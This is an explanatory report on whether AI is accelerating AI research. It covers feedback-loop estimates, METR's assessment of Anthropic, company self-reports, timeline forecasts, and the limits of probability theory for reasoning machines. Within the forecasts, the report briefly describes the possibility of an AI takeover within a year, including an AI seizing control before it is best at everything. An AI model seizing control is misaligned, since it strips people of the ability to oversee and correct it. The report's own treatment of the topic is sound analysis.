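Estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, show how much the answer depends on the treatment of computing power. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a growth rate of 1.1 in natural logarithms. The corresponding rates are 0.85 for labour and 1.3 for experimental computing power. If all the progress is attributed to labour, r is 1.1/0.85 = 1.3, and the loop speeds up. If two-thirds is attributed to computing power, r falls to just under 1. But AI multiplies only the labour, which has the remaining third of the weight, so the effective return is about a third of r, or roughly 0.3. On these figures the loop is clearly too weak to speed up, but a different weight on computing power could reverse that conclusion. Ho and Whitfill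 propose that companies settle the question with experiments, for instance by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold in terms of capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many AI benchmarks. They estimate that tripling software efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. In recent years, research effort also had to triple for efficiency to triple. For the loop to sustain itself, a seven-point gain in capability must therefore triple research effort by itself, an increase of about 15% per point.

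They compare this with what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Around that time, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so the loop had a little over half the strength it needed. This probably overstates the loop's strength, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and because engineering labour is only part of research effort.

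The 9% is also an average over a period in which the gain per point was rising. A few points mattered little when models could barely write code, but could matter a lot as models become able to run whole projects. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". They regard the effect of greater capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the paper's model. Ord is cautious for a more general reason. A measurement over a short stretch of progress can't confirm or exclude an explosion, since the strength of the loop may change later.

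### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, infers researchers' productivity from the pace of progress. In November 2026, colleagues of hers reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that Anthropic's researchers must have become much more than twice as productive to produce that speedup.

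Cotra begins with effective compute, which grows through better algorithms and more computing power. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double, since ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of the growth, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up, and AI's share of it, are uncertain.

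Algorithmic progress depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas formula that gives the two roughly equal weights, so if computing power is fixed, research output rises roughly with the square root of labour. Making research 2 to 3 times faster would then require about 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

This would be enough to double the pace at first, but faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing to sustain the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months, the necessary uplift might be about tenfold. She calls the figure very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

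Cotra compares the tenfold speedup to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes outside. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because there are no extra colleagues to coordinate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) likewise stress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, their estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic, is a far greater achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

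The agreement between Cotra's tenfold and the staff's twelvefold is weaker evidence than it looks. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on computing power, her range of 4 to 9 becomes 2³ to 3³, or 8 to 27, while the formula with ρ = −0.2 gives about 4.5 to 12. Almost any answer the staff gave would fit a range that wide. The more AI research depends on computing power, the more productive AI must already have made researchers to explain a doubled pace, and the less the next increase in their productivity will achieve, which complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate.

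Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, with each gain in capability speeding up researchers further. A naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if the feedback loop is above its threshold, and a doubled pace is not enough to show that it is.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Six weeks before Cotra's essay, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even with fully autonomous AI researchers. He still expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

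Naam uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to describe the strength of the loop. Their own calibration found the loop too weak by less than a factor of two. If the loop is instead 5 to 10 times too weak and their other figures stay the same, each point on the capabilities index adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, compared with the 9% they calculated and the 15% they require.

Naam's evidence suggests why someone might choose so low a value. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If research effort had risen 1.6-fold over the 16 index points that Cunningham and colleagues considered, the gain would be about 3% per point, or a fifth of what the loop needs. But the number of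 experiments may understate the benefit, because it can't rise much when chips are scarce, and AI may help mainly by making each experiment more informative.

Naam also argues that companies can't make up for the weakness by running more agents. In the tests he reviews, large groups of agents finish work sooner but are little better at solving harder problems. In the simple model, this corresponds to a low value of a. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That would be a counterexample only if a smaller group would have achieved much less, which the solution doesn't show.

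Naam and Cotra disagree first about how much AI adds to research today. Cotra infers it from the pace of progress, while Naam estimates it from evidence about AI's inputs and useful work. If algorithmic progress had sped up only 1.6-fold, as OpenAI's experiments did, overall progress would be 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, at the bottom of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic. The two companies may differ, but METR's central estimate counts against a contribution that small. Naam made his case before METR's report came out.

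Their deeper disagreement is about how much the next improvement will add. With research effort scaling as the square root of labour, Cotra's tenfold increase in labour raises research effort about threefold. If that gain came from the latest seven points of capability, the loop has reached the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model, but if it took 16 points, the loop is still well short. So someone can accept Cotra's whole derivation and still agree with Naam that there will be no runaway.

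Naam and Cotra even draw on the same observation, that Anthropic needs ever better AI to maintain its pace. Naam concludes that returns diminish steeply, while Cotra concludes that AI's contribution must be growing quickly, because the pace has held. Both inferences are sound, and the outcome depends on which effect grows faster, which is again the comparison of a with b.

The best evidence on that is not public. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one of METR's central conclusions is that its investigators saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This bears directly on Naam's case, and the investigators had unusual access to the company. But according to Cotra, the published report leaves out most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't estimate the gain per point.

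### From faster software to a Singularity

A self-sustaining loop would still have to produce the right kind of intelligence. In the simple model, S is efficiency, so only the quantity of AI labour explodes. If a researcher can't have a certain kind of idea, a billion copies of that researcher may never have it either. Ord makes the related point that much recent progress in training has come from rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, and that even unlimited computing power might not help much with work that nobody can score automatically.

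Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, which could advance rapidly on their own, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part holds it back. For example, if two necessary steps in training cost the same and AI makes one of them free, overall efficiency only doubles. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects this sort of friction to be normal. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that adding agents and computing power brings more waste and repetition, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

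Armstrong and Sotala distinguish the grind of research from its insights, and AI may automate the grind well before it supplies the insights. If a Singularity requires a theoretical breakthrough, a loop that only makes existing methods more efficient could run for years without reaching it. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores might discover a far more efficient way to learn, which would quickly spread to everything else.

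In 2023 Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to *The AI explosion might never happen*. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) gave a 60% chance that, once AI can fully automate AI research, a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one. The pace depends on the initial speed-up, the returns to further research and the distance to the limits of efficiency. Lifland and colleagues applied a simple model of Davidson's to the situation of November 2026 and got superintelligence in about a year, if the loop of AI improving AI is self-sustaining.

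A Singularity could arrive within 15 years without an explosion. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published both of Naam's essays on his blog, was agnostic about the explosion but expected the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" either way. By late November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he had come to doubt that people worried about AI safety should be arguing about the explosion at all. But it matters a good deal for the date of a Singularity, because a loop above its threshold could turn decades of progress into a few years, while below the threshold the pace would depend on how fast companies can add chips, money and people.

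## How much is AI speeding up AI research in 2026, and what dates do forecasters now give?

The pace of progress at Anthropic has probably about doubled, mostly because of AI, and several forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 or 2028. Many of these new dates depend on the estimate of a doubling, which has wide error bars and which outsiders can only partly check.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

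The fullest outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's evaluators, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

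METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, which covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of models, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Converting the share of tasks a model solves into an index of ability also requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Under other assumptions, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'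 models.

Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate of progress. The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. But Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any later rise look bigger.

METR also used other evidence to reach its overall judgement. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

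AI's share of this acceleration is harder to estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80%. Anthropic's staff have no consensus on the share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

A new kind of model can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, well inside METR's baseline period, so their arrival can't easily explain a change that began a year later.

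For now, AI mostly helps with research that people still direct. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. AI cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life".

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need this material to judge whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. But it may not be decisive, because METR wrote that much of it had several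 plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

There were smaller problems too. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One evaluator had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the evaluator's work.

Even if every redaction were lifted, the central figure would apply mainly to well-specified tasks. A benchmark needs clear instructions and gradable answers, and much research has neither. An engineer can test whether a program runs faster, but there is no known correct answer for which line of research to pursue next year.

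The benchmarks are also running out of hard tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI raised this problem in the spring, after Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's test suite. METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on the model's ability, so the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artifact. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Running out of hard tasks would normally hide progress, but it also makes the newest models' scores less reliable, and a claim of acceleration depends on those scores.

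The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation could plausibly be the reason. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reads the November findings as showing that Anthropic has now crossed it. Plausible estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so the public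 benchmark data can't settle whether the company is above or below 2.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of the share of the company's AI research that AI does. As of August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading", one step below full autonomy, means that AI does most of a task from a high-level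 instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

A company's own model is not an ideal judge of how much that model does. The bigger limitation is that Claude's 26% share of the work doesn't measure its share of the progress. If Claude leads the routine tasks, progress is still limited by how fast researchers can do the rest.

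The trend is also hard to extrapolate, because two data points aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 90% around the end of 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same points, which is the usual pattern when a new technology replaces an old one, reaches 90% in about February 2027.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's estimate that its agents do three days of work for each day that a human researcher does.

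Spending has risen even faster. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that the tenth of its researchers who use AI most went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. But spending is an input to research, and OpenAI itself warned that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast. Naam made the same point about OpenAI's token use.

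OpenAI followed this in November with a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on where its agents still perform unevenly. Agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers choose what to delegate, and if they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate can stay flat while the agents get much better. This could explain why 46% seems low for an intern that can do several days' work.

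In a July note, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold increase in code output by Anthropic's researchers implies for their overall productivity. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a Cobb–Douglas formula gives an overall productivity increase of 8^0.5, or 2.8 times. If coding took 30% of the time, the formula gives 1.9 times. Both figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it.

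Researchers' own impressions are the weakest evidence. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October came from emoji votes in informal Slack polls. METR (2026) has good reason to distrust such answers, since participants in its study of early 2025 overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by 40 percentage points on average. In May, METR (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

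### Can AI choose the right experiments?

If computing power for experiments is the bottleneck, faster coding helps only up to a point, and AI has to get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests this ability directly with eight open-ended research problems like those at leading AI companies. The model designs an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. It must stop after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a standard AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Because every model uses the same coding agent, a model can't score higher just by being a better programmer.

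Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. A model that matches that attempt's score with half the computing power counts as twice as good. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. This advantage has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

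However, the final scores show no such acceleration and have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The two results are compatible because the last few points on a hard problem take a lot of computing. For example, if an expert reaches a score of 80 after 40 hours, and a model reaches 80 after 17 hours but finishes at 83, the model is more than twice as efficient even though its final answer is barely better.

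Forecasts depend heavily on how fast the efficiency advantage grows. If it keeps doubling every three months, it will rise from 2.3 to about 37 in a year, and the shortage of chips will matter much less. At the old rate, it would reach only about 4.

TasteVal also gives the model a problem to work on, and AI seems worse at finding problems than at working on them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers mostly agreed. Human researchers matched the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly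 fail to choose better questions. These are small tests in different fields, but they fit a pattern in which AI improves existing methods quickly and has more trouble deciding which new idea is worth pursuing.

### The AI Futures Project moves its dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario contained many specific numbers, so the group could grade it later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion. Progress on a well-known coding benchmark was far behind, with the best score rising from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025 against a prediction of 85%.

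At 65% of the scenario's pace, take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. By July, new data had raised the estimated pace to 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%.

The METR report changed the group's forecasts sharply. Lifland and colleagues now all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no major deliberate slowdown in development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group estimates that AI's contribution to the pace of progress is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the scenario's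 other measures had been running late.

They used several methods to date SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing productivity gain from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
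| Extend staff's own estimates of their productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods rely on data from the same company, and several use the same METR report. The last method needs particular caution because it relies on a few simulated histories. Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's findings to mean that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and kept only the simulations that fit. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave that speed-up less than a 4% chance. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, which makes the history more realistic, the predicted dates became later.

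Bayes' theorem shows why a surprising measurement shouldn't simply replace an earlier belief. Suppose METR's methods would produce a figure this high 70% of the time if the true speed-up is at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it is smaller. Someone who really believed the 4% should then raise it to

0.04 × 0.7 / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 23%.

The 70% and 10% are made up for the example, and a good reply to it is that the model may have been wrong, in which case 4% was never a sensible starting point. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, and thinks the companies' own statements should have changed people's minds months ago. But if the model was wrong, its few surviving runs are a poor guide to what happens next. The simple extrapolations are probably better evidence, and they point to the second half of 2027 or the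 first half of 2028.

### Other forecasters

Patel said that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. His main reason is how quickly AI has advanced in mathematics.

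Christiano gave the most alarming forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

Mowshowitz is more cautious. He gives SAR in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. Small differences in how fast exponential progress accelerates lead to large differences in dates, so he wants plans that work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later.

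Earlier in the year, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on a forum for AI researchers and forecasters, gave a median estimate of three years until AGI. It based this on how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete. That length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning and could no longer increase that share as quickly. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this slowdown has not yet happened, although the predicted period has a year left.

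Broader panels have given later dates, but the available figures are older. In early 2023, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, gave a median date of 2041 for an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test. In December 2024, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. The Metaculus definition also requires the AI to control a robot well enough to assemble a model car.

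In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its panel of several hundred AI experts and other forecasters. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to agree in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, in which it can compress years of research into days or weeks. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's system solved one in 2026. This suggests that the experts expected AI to advance in research more slowly than it has, though one early success doesn't discredit the panel.

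Naam, the most detailed of the current sceptics, argues against a runaway feedback loop, but he too expects very fast progress. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new technology. Their claim is mainly about AI's effects in the world, so someone could accept it and still expect a SAR in 2027, at least if an AI company can use its own system without waiting for anyone else to change.

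### Why the dates differ

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6–12 months | Judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | Extrapolations and simulation |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Extrapolations and simulation |
| Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Judgement |
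| Patel | Nov 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Comparison with mathematics |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | AGI | Median of 3 years | Trend in task length |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2025 | "Rapid" scenario in 2030 | 23% | Expert panel |
| Metaculus | Dec 2024 | AGI, including robotics | Median 2031 | Combined public forecasts |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI better and cheaper at every task | Median 2047 | Survey of researchers |
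| Samotsvety | Early 2023 | AI that passes a demanding Turing test | Median 2041 | Combined group forecast |

Much of the spread among the forecasts of November 2026 comes from their different milestones. Patel's 2030 is the year by which he expects a milestone close to TED-AI, while the AI Futures Project's 2027 is the year in which it thinks SAR will probably arrive. For AI that matches the best AI researchers, the two give nearly the same dates. Christiano's forecast is for an AI takeover, which is a different kind of event because an AI might seize control before it was the best at everything, or might never try to.

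Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project are on opposite sides of 50% on SAR itself, but their estimates may differ by only ten or twenty percentage points. The difference would be hard to notice if both had published full probability distributions instead of headlines.

Differences in milestones explain much less of the gap between these forecasts and the older panels. Samotsvety's Turing test is arguably easier than TED-AI, yet its median date is more than a decade later. Most of that difference probably reflects what people knew in early 2023, before GPT-4 came out. Kokotajlo's change of mind shows that even people who follow AI full time can revise their dates quickly.

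Forecasts made at the same time for the same milestone also differ, especially on how late it could come. In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project estimated when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, just over two years later. But Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would happen by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070. Lifland's August forecast therefore left more than a 10% chance that this first step would come after 2056, when the 30-year window closes. He has since moved his forecasts earlier.

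## What can standard probability theory not do for a reasoning machine?

The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 mostly extend trends in what AI can do, and they don't depend on anyone proving a theorem first. Another view is that a Singularity must wait for theoretical advances, some of which might be needed in probability theory. Probability theory is a sensible candidate because, although it is the best general account of reasoning under uncertainty, it breaks down in known ways when the reasoner has limited time to think and is itself part of the world.

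### Degrees of belief

Probability theory represents a belief as a number from 0 to 1. A set of beliefs is coherent if certainties get probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives add up. So if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A.

The usual argument for coherence involves bets. Suppose someone believes there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't, and will bet at those odds. A bookmaker sells them one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, for 60 cents each. The bettor pays $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Only coherent beliefs are safe from Dutch books, and Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s argued that rational beliefs must be safe from them.

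Bayes' rule governs how beliefs should change. After evidence E, the new probability of a hypothesis H is

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

For example, suppose 1% of the coins in a bag have two heads and the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin and tosses ten heads in a row, which a fair coin does once in 1,024 attempts. The probability that the coin has two heads rises from 1% to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,024), or about 91%.

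### An ideal reasoner

In that example, the bag supplied both the hypotheses and their starting probabilities, but a machine in an unfamiliar world has neither. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to supply them. His hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have generated the data, and a program of l bits gets a starting weight of 2^−l, so each extra bit halves the weight. The reasoner discards every program that disagrees with the data and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

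After the digits 01010101, for instance, one surviving program prints "01" forever, and another prints "01" four times and then switches to zeros. If the second program needs 15 more bits to describe the switch, it gets 1/32,768 of the first program's weight. The method therefore gives simple explanations more weight without ruling out complicated ones.

Solomonoff's method also learns quickly. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the method gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^−1000. The probability it gives the sequence so far falls by at least half each time it gives the correct next digit a chance of 50% or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence is.

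Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extended the method from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats. It scores each possible plan by

sum over all environment programs q of 2^(−length of q) × total reward from the plan in q,

and follows the plan with the highest score. Suppose two programs still fit everything AIXI has observed, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so the simpler one has four times the weight. Pressing the left button earns 1 point if the simpler program is right and nothing otherwise. Pressing the right button earns 5 points if the longer program is right and nothing otherwise. The left button scores 4 × 1 = 4 and the right button 1 × 5 = 5, so AIXI presses the right button even though it thinks the simpler program is probably correct.

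Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He also pointed out that unlimited computing power would not by itself solve AI. It would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has defined the problem of driving precisely enough to give to a computer. He proposed AIXI as a definition of AI as a whole. AIXI is a theoretical breakthrough but not an algorithmic advance, since nobody can run it.

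### Certainty about everything provable

Coherence requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a claim's logical consequences as of the claim itself. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and it is a problem when the reasoner has to think about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so in logic "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must give the claim a probability of 0. Coherence therefore rules out the sensible answer for anyone who hasn't done the calculation, which is about 10%.

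The same paper mentions the Riemann hypothesis as a conjecture that had "quite a bit of evidence" behind it but no proof. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. A coherent reasoner who accepted the proof's axioms had to be certain of the hypothesis in 2016, and even in 1859, when Bernhard Riemann proposed it, so the proof would have taught such a reasoner nothing.

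A machine that has to find proofs must estimate which conjectures are probably true and which approaches are promising. A coherent reasoner can't be unsure about either, so coherence is a poor guide for such a machine.

The betting argument also requires too much. Anyone who had the proof on 19 November could have paid 95 cents, without risk, for a ticket worth $1 if the Riemann hypothesis was true. By the argument's standard, every mathematician who still had doubts was irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the philosopher Ellery Eells made this objection in 1990, pointing out that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the customer doesn't.

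One possible repair is to require B to be at least as probable as A only once somebody has proved that A implies B. This permits doubt before the proof but doesn't specify how much is reasonable. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, many people became more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly two. Standard probability theory has no way to calculate how much more confident they should have been.

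Scientists run into the same difficulty. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory when Einstein showed that general relativity explained it, and physicists rightly counted this as strong evidence for the new theory. A perfect Bayesian would have included general relativity among its hypotheses from the start and worked out all its consequences, so Einstein's calculation could not have changed its confidence in the theory. Old evidence can make people more confident in a theory because they think of theories late and work out the consequences slowly, and any real machine will do the same.

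Good had recognised the problem of logical omniscience by 1950, fifteen years before he described the intelligence explosion.

### A calculation nobody can finish

Another defect of Solomonoff's method is that no computer can carry it out. It requires adding up the weights of all the programs that reproduce the data, but some programs run forever without printing another digit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them.

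Cleverer programming can't get round this. Suppose some program could predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s as well as Solomonoff's method does. A second program could then run the first and, at each step, print the digit to which the first gives the lower probability. The output is a computable sequence, so Solomonoff's method would give the correct digit a chance of 50% or less only a limited number of times. The first program would do so every time. No program can therefore predict all computable sequences as well as Solomonoff's method.

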